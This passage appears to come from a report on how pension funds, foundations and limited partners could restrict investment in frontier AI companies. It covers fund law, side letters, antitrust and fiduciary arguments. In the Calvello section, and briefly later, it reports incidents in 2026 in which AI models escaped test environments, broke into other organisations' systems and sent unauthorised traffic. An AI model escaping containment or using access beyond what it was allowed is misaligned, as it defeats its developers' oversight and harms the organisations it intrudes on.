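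The section also has safe harbours, a list of activities that do not count as control. A limited partner may advise the general partner, or cause it to act or refrain from acting, on any matter. It may sit on a committee, vote to remove the general partner and take part in decisions about investments. The list also covers other matters stated in the partnership agreement or any other agreement, which would include a side letter. How often the partner uses these powers makes no difference. An AI ban, an excuse right and a veto over each AI deal fit within the list, and so would Rigmora's right to approve every project and budget if Delaware law governed the partnership. The safe harbours protect a limited partner that has such powers but do not grant them, so it still has to obtain them by contract.

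In Minnesota, a limited partner keeps its limited liability even if it takes part in management, according to Aaron Hall's *Limited Partnerships*.

British law is stricter. Under the Limited Partnerships Act 1907, a limited partner that takes part in management is liable for all the debts the firm incurs during that time, even to creditors who knew it was a limited partner. Since 2017, there has been a list of permitted activities for limited partners in funds that register as private fund limited partnerships. They may take part in decisions about whether to approve a particular investment or type of investment that the manager proposes, and about whether a given partner joins an investment. A veto over AI deals and an excuse right should therefore be safe. In a British partnership without that status, a ban on AI deals written into the agreement at the start carries less risk than a right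 to judge each deal, because the ban leaves the partner with nothing to decide while the fund is running.

### What the general partner owes the other investors

A general partner manages the fund for all its limited partners. If it turns down a promising AI company because one pension fund asked it to, the other limited partners could claim that it sacrificed their returns.

The fund agreement can remove this conflict. Section 17-1101 of the Delaware statute, as reproduced by LegalFix, lets the partners expand, restrict or eliminate the general partner's duties, including its fiduciary duties. Mondaq's *Duties of Partners in Delaware Partnerships* explains that a general partner has no authority to act against a specific purpose set out in the agreement, so it does not breach its duty by declining to do so. If the agreement states that the fund will not invest in frontier AI companies, a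 limited partner has no grounds to complain later that the fund missed a rise in Anthropic's shares.

An AI ban therefore doesn't require a general waiver of fiduciary duties, and a pension fund should be wary of accepting a waiver in exchange for a ban. After a valid waiver, limited partners can rely only on the contract to control the manager's conduct. Delaware courts leave the duties in place unless the waiver is clear.

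The agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. According to the law firm Morris James, it forbids arbitrary or unreasonable conduct that would deny the other side the benefits of the bargain. Courts typically use it only to fill gaps that neither side anticipated. Limited partners might invoke it if a general partner with the power to add companies to a list of restricted AI companies added one to save the deal for another fund it manages. They would have much less chance of using it to obtain an AI safety condition that they could have negotiated but didn't.

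A fund-wide ban in a side letter lacks the protection that one in the fund agreement has, because the other investors never accepted it. Even an excuse right can increase what they must contribute to an investment. If partners with 40 percent of the commitments opt out of a $100 million AI investment, the ILPA model's suggested cap, on its narrower reading, lets the general partner call $90 million from the rest instead of $60 million. A foundation with 6 percent of the commitments could then have $9 million in one AI company instead of the $6 million it expected. It would have little ground for complaint if the agreement it signed allowed excuse rights and stated the cap.

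### Rules on preferential terms

In August 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that would have given the foundation more information. Managers would have had to disclose preferential economic terms to prospective investors before they joined, and other preferential terms, including most AI excuse rights, afterwards. The rules would also have banned some preferential rights to withdraw money or receive information if the manager expected them to harm other investors.

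The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down all these rules in June 2024 in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*. It held that one statutory provision the SEC relied on protects retail customers, not investors in private funds, and that the SEC's power to prevent fraud did not justify the rules either.

Under older rules that remain in force, a fund manager owes the fund a federal fiduciary duty and may not mislead the fund's investors. The SEC says a contract can shape the fiduciary duty but not waive it entirely. If a general partner told a foundation investing in the fund that all partners share in every deal, when it had already given a pension fund the right to be excused from AI deals, the statement could be misleading. But no general federal rule requires the general partner to give the foundation the side letter granting that right.

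Delaware Code section 17-305 lets a limited partner demand the written partnership agreement and other information that is just and reasonable. The general partner can withhold information that it believes in good faith could damage the fund if disclosed, or that it has promised a third party to keep confidential. A foundation that wants to see other investors' side letters should bargain for copies before it joins the fund.

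European investors have stronger rights. The EU's Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive requires a fund manager to tell investors, before they join, about any preferential treatment, the type of investor that receives it, and any relevant links between the recipient and the manager. A French insurer might read that certain public pension funds can opt out of AI investments, without learning which funds. American managers that market their funds in the EU must make this disclosure too. Managers authorised in the EU must also ensure that preferential terms do not put other investors at an overall material disadvantage. The vacated American rules applied a test of harm only to certain rights to withdraw money and receive information.

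### When separate exclusions become an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pension fund that decides on its own not to buy OpenAI shares has made no agreement. Independent parallel conduct is also lawful, so ten funds can refuse in the same month if each decides for itself, perhaps after reading the same news about a dangerous model.

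However, an agreement need not be in writing, and courts can infer one from circumstances. They would be more suspicious if the funds' staff exchanged drafts before their boards voted, or if each fund promised to exclude OpenAI only if the others did. Courts also ask whether the decision would have made sense for an investor acting alone.

Trustees who want to slow AI development have a stronger case for an exclusion if many large investors adopt it too. But a record that the board acted only because the others had promised to do the same would also be evidence of an agreement.

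A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically, chiefly when firms with market power try to cut off a rival's suppliers or customers. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits. Pension funds compete with each other to buy investments but not with OpenAI to sell AI models, so courts would probably apply the rule of reason to a boycott of OpenAI by pension funds.

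### *Texas v. BlackRock*

In the most important test of investors' joint action, Texas and 12 other states allege that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard agreed to use their shares in coal producers to reduce output in the name of protecting the climate. Together, the three asset managers owned about 25 to 34 percent of each of seven listed producers and smaller stakes in two more. The states claim that the scheme raised customers' electricity bills.

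The states point to the managers' membership of climate initiatives, their public statements, their meetings with coal executives and their votes against directors. They also cite market data showing that between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose 25.5 percent while the listed producers cut output by 19.2 percent. In the South Powder River Basin, a coalfield in Wyoming, listed producers cut output by 18.2 percent while privately owned ones raised theirs by 6.1 percent.

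The managers reply that 2020 is the right starting year, and output rose from then until 2022. The states prefer 2019 because the pandemic had depressed energy demand by 2020. Neither comparison alone shows that the managers caused any change.

On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let all the antitrust claims proceed. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so his *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) decides only whether they would amount to a violation. He found an agreement plausible partly because BlackRock and Vanguard had joined a climate initiative on the same day and State Street had followed within weeks, and partly because the managers shared a moral commitment to fighting climate change. Investors who publicly share a moral objection to AI could face the same inference.

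The states also sued under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids buying or holding shares when doing so may substantially lessen competition. The section exempts people who buy shares solely for investment and don't use them to lessen competition. The managers argued that the exemption protected them as passive investors with minority stakes. Kernodle held that an investor can lose the exemption by voting or applying other pressure, even without seeking control of the company. In its *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update*, the law firm Gibson Dunn called this use of section 7 against index fund managers unprecedented.

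Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, give the states documents and witnesses, and stop using its shareholdings to direct companies' business strategies, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). It also promised not to influence companies' conduct by threatening to withdraw investments. These promises, as described publicly, are not limited to coal, so Vanguard probably can't threaten to sell its Alphabet shares unless Google delays a model. The settlement does not bind Vanguard's clients or other managers.

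In the case against them, BlackRock and State Street argued that their investments were too far removed from retail electricity prices, according to Perera (2026) in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*. The judge narrowed the suit in November 2026 but let Iowa and Nebraska pursue claims on behalf of their electricity consumers, Jarvis (2026) reports in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*. No court is known to have found that the managers did what the states allege.

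Excluding a company is different from what the states accuse the three managers of doing. Section 7 is of little relevance to an investor that excludes an AI company, because the investor has no shares to use against it. An investor that keeps its shares and threatens to sell them unless the company delays a model is much closer to the coal case. Section 1 applies to agreements whether or not the investors own shares.

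### What investors could do together

**A shared disclosure standard.** Suppose ten pension funds ask every frontier AI company to publish the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, and each fund decides alone whether to invest in a company that refuses. Nobody has agreed to withhold money or reduce output, and investors get better information. This is the safest of the three plans, but it still carries some risk. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that the court in the coal case relied partly on claims that the managers had aligned their votes on disclosure. The states also allege that the managers pressed producers to reveal information about future output. The pension funds should therefore ask for safety results and leave out release dates and planned computing capacity, which rival developers could use to coordinate.

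If the same ten pension funds agree to stay out of OpenAI's next private round, a court would ask how their refusal affected competition, so the legal risk would grow with the financial pressure they put on OpenAI. OpenAI would have little basis for a claim if other investors filled the round on the same terms. Harm to competition would be easier to show if the refusal left OpenAI short of money while Google and Anthropic pulled ahead, especially if the funds owned shares in those rivals.

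The social media company X made a similar claim when it sued brands over an alleged advertising boycott. A lower court dismissed the case. According to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others told the appeals court that X had simply lost customers to competitors. Pension funds could likewise say that each found a better investment, but that would be hard to maintain if they had signed a joint pledge.

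Investors acting together might also claim a constitutional right to boycott for a political cause. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a peaceful boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who wanted equal treatment. In 1990, it denied that protection to lawyers in Washington who refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Investors who want safer AI have a public aim, but they may profit from the boycott if they own shares in the target's competitors.

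An AI covenant in a fund agreement is also an agreement among investors, but it limits only what they buy through that fund. Each investor can still invest in OpenAI outside the fund, so an antitrust challenge would be difficult. A covenant that also barred investors from buying OpenAI shares outside the fund would look much more like a group boycott.

**A joint demand to slow development.** If investors agreed to press several AI companies to train fewer models or release them later, their conduct would come closest to the coal allegations, because customers would get less of the product. The investors could argue that slower development would be safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous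 buildings. Kernodle likewise wrote in the coal case that "antitrust law does not yield to the prevailing social policy of the day."

Proving harm might still be difficult, because ordinary shareholders cannot elect a majority of Anthropic's board and so could not force the company to slow down even if they all voted together. The ten funds could pursue the same aim more safely by asking Congress together to regulate the training of large models, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint requests for legislation.

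### State laws against boycotts

Texas passed Senate Bill 13 in 2021 to discourage investors from abandoning oil and gas. The law requires the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, to list financial firms that boycott energy companies. State investment funds must sell their holdings in listed firms, and companies that contract with the state must certify that they do not boycott energy companies. The law's definition of a boycott includes "taking any action" intended to penalise energy companies or limit business with them, unless the action has an "ordinary business purpose" (Jones Day, *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Anti-Boycott Statute Unconstitutional*, 2026).

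*Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the comptroller had listed more than a dozen financial companies and about 332 investment funds by early 2026. Large state funds, including the Teacher Retirement System of Texas, withdrew billions of dollars from listed firms. KSAT's *Texas law barring state investment in firms boycotting fossil fuels declared unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the comptroller removed BlackRock from the list in June 2025, after it left two climate initiatives. The law and the coal lawsuit probably both added to the pressure on BlackRock to leave those initiatives.

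In February 2026, Judge Alan Albright of the federal court for western Texas declared the law unconstitutional and barred the state from enforcing it. He held that it penalised protected speech, such as warnings about the risks of fossil fuels, and that its terms were too vague for companies to know what it prohibited. He struggled to think of any conduct the law would treat as a boycott that was not also protected expression.

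On 29 May, the Fifth Circuit suspended that decision during the state's appeal, in a one-sentence order that did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Judge James Ho wrote separately that the law "is about spending, not speech", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*. In his view, Texas may choose which firms receive its money, much as a pension fund may choose its managers. Within a week of the order, Texas said it would resume enforcement.

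The judges who heard the appeal on 5 November appeared less comfortable with the law. The panel said there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in it (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law*). No decision is known yet, so managers still have to comply. In April 2026, the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that a similar state law could not apply to the Oklahoma Public Employees Retirement System, according to Wilson.

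The Texas law protects fossil fuel companies, not AI developers. A manager that refuses to finance a data centre's power plant because it burns gas might be boycotting an energy company. If it refuses because the data centre trains frontier models, the law probably doesn't apply, although the comptroller has listed firms that claimed an ordinary business purpose. The distinction may come up more often as AI developers use more power. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, welcomed the Vanguard settlement partly because AI was increasing demand for energy, and BlackRock has returned to favour in Texas while investing in data centres and the gas plants that supply them, according to *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026).

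Laws that bar investing for non-financial aims apply to investments in AI companies even if they do not mention AI. A law Florida adopted in 2023 requires the state's public pension funds to base investment decisions on financial factors alone, so the funds could not exclude Anthropic merely to slow AI development.

It is unclear whether any state passed a law in 2025 or 2026 that specifically penalises boycotts of technology or AI companies. A legislature could write one by replacing energy companies with AI developers in the Texas law. An asset manager that offered a fund without frontier AI companies might then appear on a state list and lose that state's pension money. A New York pension fund could still lawfully exclude those companies, but it might have more trouble finding a large manager willing to offer such a fund.

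## The arguments from duty to beneficiaries, for and against restricting AI investment

Trustees who restrict AI investments usually have to show how the restriction serves the people whose money they hold. The best arguments support questioning AI companies and attaching conditions to investment. Refusing to invest is harder to justify, because it can cost more and one owner rarely has enough influence to make the cost worthwhile.

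### A duty to ask

Angelo Calvello, a consultant and trustee of the Woodridge Police Pension Fund, argued in Institutional Investor in August 2026 that many trustees may already be failing in their duty of care. His argument has three premises:

1. Trustees must investigate any risk that is foreseeable and material (large enough to matter to the portfolio), even if the company does not disclose it.
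2. The safety of frontier AI systems is such a risk.
3. Few asset owners ask about it.

If all three are true, an owner that never asks may be in breach of its duty.

Calvello uses "safety" to mean whether a system does what its developers intend, especially under stress or as it becomes more capable. He treats this as separate from bias and privacy, which many investors already cover. His main evidence comes from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that, during tests, its own models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

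After these incidents, trustees can hardly call the risk unforeseeable, but it is less clear whether it is material. Calvello calls it "unpriced", but he shows only that owners rarely ask about it, and a share price can reflect a risk that most owners ignore. Both incidents were public when Anthropic listed in November, and investors still ordered nearly seven times the shares available. They may have underestimated the danger or judged that such break-ins would cost the company little. Materiality also depends on the size of the holding. A fund with $20 million of Anthropic shares in a $10 billion portfolio would lose 0.2 percent if the shares became worthless. The risk is more plausibly material for a fund that also owns the large technology companies and hundreds of businesses that use their models.

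Even a material risk doesn't require exclusion. Calvello compares AI safety to credit risk, and a lender that finds a borrower risky can charge more or demand covenants instead of refusing the loan. He proposes a list of questions for private equity managers, including who outside a company can verify its controls, how quickly the fund would learn of a failure, and whether anyone has the authority to halt deployment and has ever used it.

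Suppose a pension fund puts these questions to a venture capital manager that wants to buy into an AI developer, and the manager has never asked the developer. The pension fund could commit money only if the manager gets answers, or negotiate a right to stay out of the investment if no independent auditor has checked the developer. If the developer refused to answer, the trustees could reasonably decline to invest because they could not judge what they were buying. An investor in a pooled index fund has less use for the argument, because nobody at the fund chooses the companies.

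Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a stricter standard for the answers. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is responsible for letting it proceed?
- Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

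An acceptable answer contains a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. So a pension fund that asked who could halt a training run would not accept "our safety committee" as an answer. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they have an interest in the demand for such reviews.

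They want investors to question every company they own that develops or uses AI, then publish which have answered. They argue that a trustee who ignores a publicly known risk cannot later claim that nobody knew. That may frighten trustees more than it should, because they can know about a risk, weigh it and keep the shares without breaching any duty. For listed shares in an American retirement plan, publicity may even help the trustees, since the Supreme Court's *Fifth Third* decision makes claims based on public information hard to win. The argument is stronger for private holdings, where trustees have no market price to rely on.

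### The universal owner argument

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that harm done by one holding lowers the value of its others. Suppose rushing out a model adds $10 billion to an AI developer's value but causes $30 billion of losses at banks, hospitals and insurers. Someone who owns only the developer gains, but a pension fund that owns 1 percent of every company gains $100 million on the developer and loses $300 million on the rest. If the fund's duty is to protect its members' total return, it should press the developer to be more careful, even if that reduces the developer's profits.

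*Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to global catastrophes, including ones that advanced AI might cause. Investors cannot avoid the losses by picking better shares, because such an event would damage nearly everything they own. As a partial parallel, the chapter cites a simulation in which diversified portfolios could hedge less than half of climate risk. It also argues that universities, churches and endowments founded to last for ever should not help to finance events that could destroy them.

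The universal owner argument can also count against restricting AI investment. If the rushed model adds $50 billion to the value of drug companies, the pension fund gains $300 million overall and should want the model released. Because an owner of the whole economy has to count the benefits of AI as well as the damage, the argument supports measures that reduce the damage and keep most of the benefits, such as better testing, more than it supports a general slowdown.

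Kemp and colleagues concede that the case for acting on either argument is unclear, and they rate investors' leverage over advanced AI as medium, compared with high for climate change. Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do both potentially dangerous work and safety research, which makes it hard to sort companies into good and bad. For technologies like this, the chapter recommends that investors start by talking with companies to agree on guidelines, for example on which contracts to disclose, and then put more pressure on companies that refuse. Investors would have the most influence when a company sells new shares or bonds. The huge funding rounds of 2026 gave them more such opportunities, but also showed how many others were willing to invest.

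### Friedman's compact

Alex Friedman, co-founder of the investment data company Novata, argues that large asset owners should together make their capital conditional on safety standards, because he expects neither governments nor companies to restrain AI in time. His 2026 Project Syndicate essay, which the Irish Examiner published as *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, uses the universal owner argument. A company may profit, or a country gain power, by taking a risk with AI, but sovereign funds, public pension funds and large endowments would lose from a disaster anywhere. He estimates that these owners manage more than $75 trillion.

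Members of the compact would first agree on what to measure and require every manager they hire to report it. They would send the combined data to an independent nonprofit, which would remove the names and publish benchmarks. Each member would then disclose how its own exposure compared. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits to receive members' money.

Friedman offers two main precedents. The first is the Sullivan Principles, labour and civil rights standards for American companies in apartheid South Africa, which Reverend Leon Sullivan wrote in 1977 and large investors adopted. They show that investors with different interests can agree on a common standard. But Friedman notes that Sullivan renounced the principles in 1987 and called for a total boycott, so he came to think that conditions were not enough. The principles were also easier to check than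 an AI standard would be, because an inspector can see whether a factory canteen is segregated, while no known test can prove that a model will stay under control.

The second is the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers created in 1971 to pool anonymous data on their losses. Each insurer could then see risks that its own records were too small to reveal. But insurers had thousands of fires and burglaries to count, whereas there has been no AI catastrophe. A similar body for AI could collect reports of lesser failures, such as models escaping test environments. These reports would help investors compare companies but would give only weak evidence about the chance or cost of a disaster. Friedman's description of the danger as "quantifiable" is therefore premature.

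Friedman's insurance comparison also covers only half of his plan. Owners can learn about a risk from pooled data, but withholding money from companies that fail an audit is a joint refusal to deal. Friedman says the compact carries no antitrust risk because it resembles the insurers' data office, but that office was itself a defendant in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), in which the Supreme Court allowed some boycott claims to proceed.

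### What a fund's sacrifice can achieve

Suppose a $100 billion pension fund restricts its AI investments and gives up 0.2 percent a year, or $200 million, to help prevent a catastrophe that would halve its portfolio. The catastrophe would cost it $50 billion. The restriction pays for itself only if the fund's own action reduces the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least:

$200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.4 percentage points

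Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent is about 1 percent a year. On that estimate, the fund would have to remove about two fifths of the risk by itself, which is a lot to ask of one investor.

The threshold doesn't depend on the fund's size. Together, ten such funds would give up $2 billion a year to protect against a $500 billion loss, which again requires a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. But the ten can combine their influence. The table assumes that each fund that joins reduces the yearly probability by 0.05 percentage points and that these effects add up.

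| Funds in the coalition | Reduction in yearly probability | Yearly benefit to each fund | Net result for a member | Net result for a similar fund outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 points | $25 million | −$175 million | +$25 million |
| 8 | 0.40 points | $200 million | $0 | +$200 million |
| 10 | 0.50 points | $250 million | +$50 million | +$250 million |

All ten funds are better off than if nobody had acted. Yet any one of them could leave, save $200 million and lose only $25 million of protection. This is the free-rider problem, and if every fund reasons this way, the coalition collapses.

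A conditional promise would help. If the agreement took effect only when all ten funds had signed, and ended if any of them left, each fund would choose between a $50 million gain and nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI developers, whose duty to stop at agreed points would begin only once enough of them had signed. Among investors, such a promise would also increase the antitrust risk.

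Cheaper measures need much less influence. A campaign of letters and meetings that cost the fund $1 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the danger by 0.002 points. The earlier estimates, for a year when the excluded companies are 20 points ahead, imply that leaving Anthropic out of the Russell 1000 would cost 0.04 percent and require a reduction of 0.08 points. Leaving the four large technology companies out of the S&P 500 would cost 3.2 percent and require a reduction of 6.4 points, several times Hubinger's estimate of the whole danger. The exclusions would cost less in an average year, but the order would probably stay the same.

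### Lost returns and lost wages

The simplest argument against a restriction is that members need the money. A worker who lost 0.2 percent of their savings a year for 30 years would end up with about 6 percent less, or $282,500 instead of $300,000. If trustees owe members the best financial outcome and AI companies will outperform the market, excluding those companies harms members.

The second condition is uncertain. Kemp and colleagues cite a comparison of portfolios with and without fossil fuel shares, which performed similarly from 1927 to 2016. They also cite a study in which leaving out any one of nine sectors of the S&P 500 made no significant difference over about three decades. If an AI exclusion cost nothing on average, even a tiny reduction in danger would justify it. But a long-run average can include many bad years, and they acknowledge that investors who kept their tobacco shares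 may have done better than those who sold. These studies also cannot show how a few companies that make up about a sixth of today's index will perform.

A less familiar objection is that a pension fund that excluded AI companies would take away some of its members' protection against losing income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a sudden improvement in AI that shifts income from ordinary workers to the owners of AI companies. Workers can protect themselves by owning such companies, but many of the shares are privately held. They therefore buy listed AI shares as a partial substitute, which pushes up the price. In the model, a 1 percent probability of the event makes the price-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly twice that of other shares.

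Few pensions hold enough AI shares to give members much protection against losing their wages to AI. A translator who earns $60,000 a year and has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 would have about $7,000 in Alphabet and Meta, by the earlier estimate. If those shares triple as AI replaces her, she gains $14,000, which is less than three months' pay, and she probably can't withdraw it until she retires. She would need $30,000 in those shares to gain a full year's pay. Retired members have no wages to protect, and the pension promised by a defined benefit scheme does not rise with AI shares.

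The theory also implies that an exclusion has a lower expected cost. If buyers pay extra for AI shares as insurance, those shares should return less on average than they otherwise would, so a fund that avoids them gives up more protection than return. The protection also covers only some outcomes. It could help a translator who loses her job, but not if a disaster closes the stock market.

A government could spread the gains more widely than pension funds can. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) proposes a public fund with a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure, which would also help workers who have no pension savings.

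### Mission hedging

A foundation that funds work on AI safety might have a reason to buy more AI shares than an ordinary investor would. If AI advances faster than expected, the foundation's work becomes more urgent, but its AI shares may also rise, which would give it more to spend when the need is greatest. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, calls this strategy mission hedging. Her example is a foundation that fights lung cancer and invests heavily in tobacco.

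In her model, a foundation invests its endowment *A*. An outside shock then changes both the return on each asset and the scale of the problem, and the foundation spends what it has to reduce the problem. Let *M* be the value to its mission of one more dollar, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the returns on AI shares and other shares. Moving a small part of the endowment from other shares to AI shares changes the foundation's expected success in proportion to the average of *M* × (*r*₁ − *r*₂), which splits into two terms:

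*A* × Cov(*M*, *r*₁ − *r*₂) + *A* × E(*M*) × E(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and E is the expected value. The first term is the gain from having more money when money does more good. The second is the effect of any difference in average returns. Mission hedging is worthwhile if the first term is positive and large enough to outweigh any loss in the second. The foundation may also have a riskier, less diversified portfolio.

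Hillebrandt's *A Generalized Strategy of Mission Hedging* extends the idea to AI and illustrates it with invented numbers for climate change. A $1 million endowment faces mild or severe warming with equal probability. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 either way. A portfolio of fossil fuel shares earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, an average of $35,000. Each $1,000 of spending buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. The fossil fuel portfolio therefore buys an average of 3,050 healthy years, compared with 2,750 for the ordinary one.

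The result depends heavily on the tenfold difference in how much good a dollar does. With the same returns, hedging is better only if a dollar does more than four times as much good in the severe case, and an AI foundation might not meet that condition. If progress were very fast, new research might come too late to help, and extra money could do less good. A serious accident could also make the foundation's work more urgent while AI shares fell.

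Another condition is that the investment must not make the problem worse. Hillebrandt argues that buying listed shares meets this condition, because other investors would buy them anyway, but warns that early funding for a harmful start-up might not. A foundation following this advice could buy Alphabet shares on the stock exchange but should be wary of a private AI funding round that was struggling to attract investors. It would also have a conflict of interest, because successful campaigns for stricter regulation could reduce its endowment.

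Mission hedging gives pension trustees no reason to buy AI shares, because their purpose is to pay pensions. Institutional Investor's *Why Endowments and Foundations Should Invest in Bad Companies* points out that they already use a related method when they choose investments that rise along with the pensions they owe. According to American Economic Association coverage of Roth Tran's paper, the strategy applies only to foundations with a specific cause. She does not recommend that universities buy oil shares as a climate hedge, and a general university endowment would have as little reason to hedge against AI.

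### Expertise and disagreement

Most trustees cannot tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, and the developers can struggle too. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Trustees who ranked developers by safety could easily exclude the wrong ones.

Calvello replies that trustees don't need to become AI researchers, just as they needn't be accountants to ask for audited accounts. But he observes that nothing like an audited financial statement exists for a model's behaviour. Until one does, trustees can more easily defend rules they can check, such as a cap on the share of the portfolio in one company or a requirement to publish test results. A board that can't judge a developer's safety also has no good basis for increasing its stake in a private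 round.

Members of a large pension fund will also disagree about AI, since some will want to stop its development, some will work for AI companies, and many will have no opinion. Universities have faced similar disagreement. *Divesting University Endowments* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2026) reports that university leaders have largely resisted demands to divest from Israel by citing fiduciary obligation, institutional neutrality or both. A pension board could likewise say that it exists to pay pensions and should not take sides.

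That is a good reply to a moral objection to AI but a weaker one to a financial concern. Members also disagree about future inflation, but trustees have to choose a figure to plan with, and they can do the same for the chance of an AI accident. Members with moral objections could still choose a separate fund without AI companies, if the scheme offers one.

### Risks to members' lives

If a pension scheme's duty to its members is measured only in money, an event that kills many of them can count as a benefit. Suppose a defined benefit scheme has $100 billion of investments and owes pensions worth $100 billion. A catastrophe kills half its members and destroys a fifth of its investments. Ignoring payments to surviving relatives, the scheme now has $80 billion and owes $50 billion, so its finances have improved by $30 billion.

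Kemp and colleagues argue that investors' responsibilities should extend beyond "purely financial matters" when members have other pressing interests at stake. Including those interests would change the free-rider calculation. Suppose the $100 billion fund has 500,000 members, the catastrophe would halve the portfolio and kill a tenth of them, and each life is valued at $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use. The deaths would add $500 billion to the $50 billion financial loss. The $200 million restriction would then break even if it reduced the yearly probability of catastrophe by about 0.036 percentage points, rather than 0.4. If every member died, the threshold would be about 0.004 percentage points.

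These thresholds are much lower, but a single fund might still not reach them. The law also gives pension trustees little room to make the calculation, because courts usually count only a pension's financial benefits.

This limit exists because, without it, trustees could spend pension money on anything that might save members' lives, including road safety or cancer research. Members did not hand over their savings for that, and they can support such causes with their own money or their votes. In the example, the restriction costs each member an average of $400 a year, and some would rather keep the money.

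A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. Kemp and colleagues propose that all institutional investors should at least promise not to contribute to global catastrophes through their investments. This duty would not require trustees to pay for road safety, because it covers only harm that their own investments help to cause. It would restrict a pension fund most when a developer needs the fund's money to train a dangerous model, and least when the fund buys existing shares from another investor.

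## What contract studies, investor surveys and holdings data show

No known public dataset records how many fund agreements or side letters restrict AI investments, so the evidence is indirect. Studies of fund contracts suggest that limited partners would struggle most to get such a restriction from managers with access to the most popular AI companies, because those managers have many other willing investors. In surveys, many limited partners worry about AI, but few feel able to judge it. Holdings data show that many pension funds are linked to AI developers, but not how much the funds invested.

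### Why AI covenants are hard to count

Private funds don't publish their agreements. For their draft law article *Opting Out of Court?* (2025), Kastiel and Nili analysed 62 of them under a confidentiality agreement. The newest of the 62 dated from 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. Kastiel and Nili recorded terms that affect lawsuits, such as arbitration and the removal of the general partner, but not which industries each fund avoids. Even a complete collection of fund agreements would miss many restrictions, because a single investor's right to be excused from certain investments is often in a side letter.

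The Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, has a questionnaire that limited partners can send to managers. The questionnaire covers whether a manager will put responsible investment commitments into the fund agreement or side letters, and which products or technologies the manager avoids. These questions are not specific to AI, and the answers normally go to the prospective investor, not the public. To count AI covenants, a researcher would have to persuade many investors or their law firms to share side letters. Until then, nobody can tell whether such covenants are rare or common but undisclosed.

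### What researchers found in fund contracts

In *The Use of Covenants* (1996), Gompers and Lerner examined 140 agreements that set up venture capital funds. The funds had similar aims and structures, but their covenants differed a great deal. Gompers and Lerner tested two explanations. The first was that covenants take effort to negotiate and enforce, so investors might insist on them only where they had most reason to distrust the manager. The second was that managers can refuse restrictions when investors have more money than good managers can take. Both mattered, and funds raised in years when a lot of new money flowed into venture capital tended to have fewer covenants. These agreements are at least thirty years old, and boom years may also attract different managers, but the pattern suggests that an AI restriction would be harder to add during an AI boom.

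Cumming and Johan's *Limited Partnership Agreements* counts the covenants used by 50 private investment funds in 17 countries, covering investment decisions, the manager's powers, types of investment, the running of the fund and limits on liability. A country's legal system had some effect on how often funds used covenants, but having managers with legal training had more. If legal skill matters that much, a ready-made AI clause that any lawyer could copy might do more to spread restrictions than a change in the law. The sample has only about three funds per country, too few to cleanly separate the effect of a country's law from that of its other features.

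Impact funds, which aim for social as well as financial results, are the nearest existing model for a fund that wants to influence AI companies. Geczy, Jeffers, Musto and Tucker found that their contracts include binding social aims and give investors more say, but usually still pay managers for financial results alone. If an AI covenant followed the same pattern, a general partner would keep its share of the profit on a forbidden investment unless the contract took it away. Impact investors also choose managers who share their aims, whereas a pension fund that asks an ordinary venture capital manager for an AI restriction can't count on the manager agreeing with its purpose.

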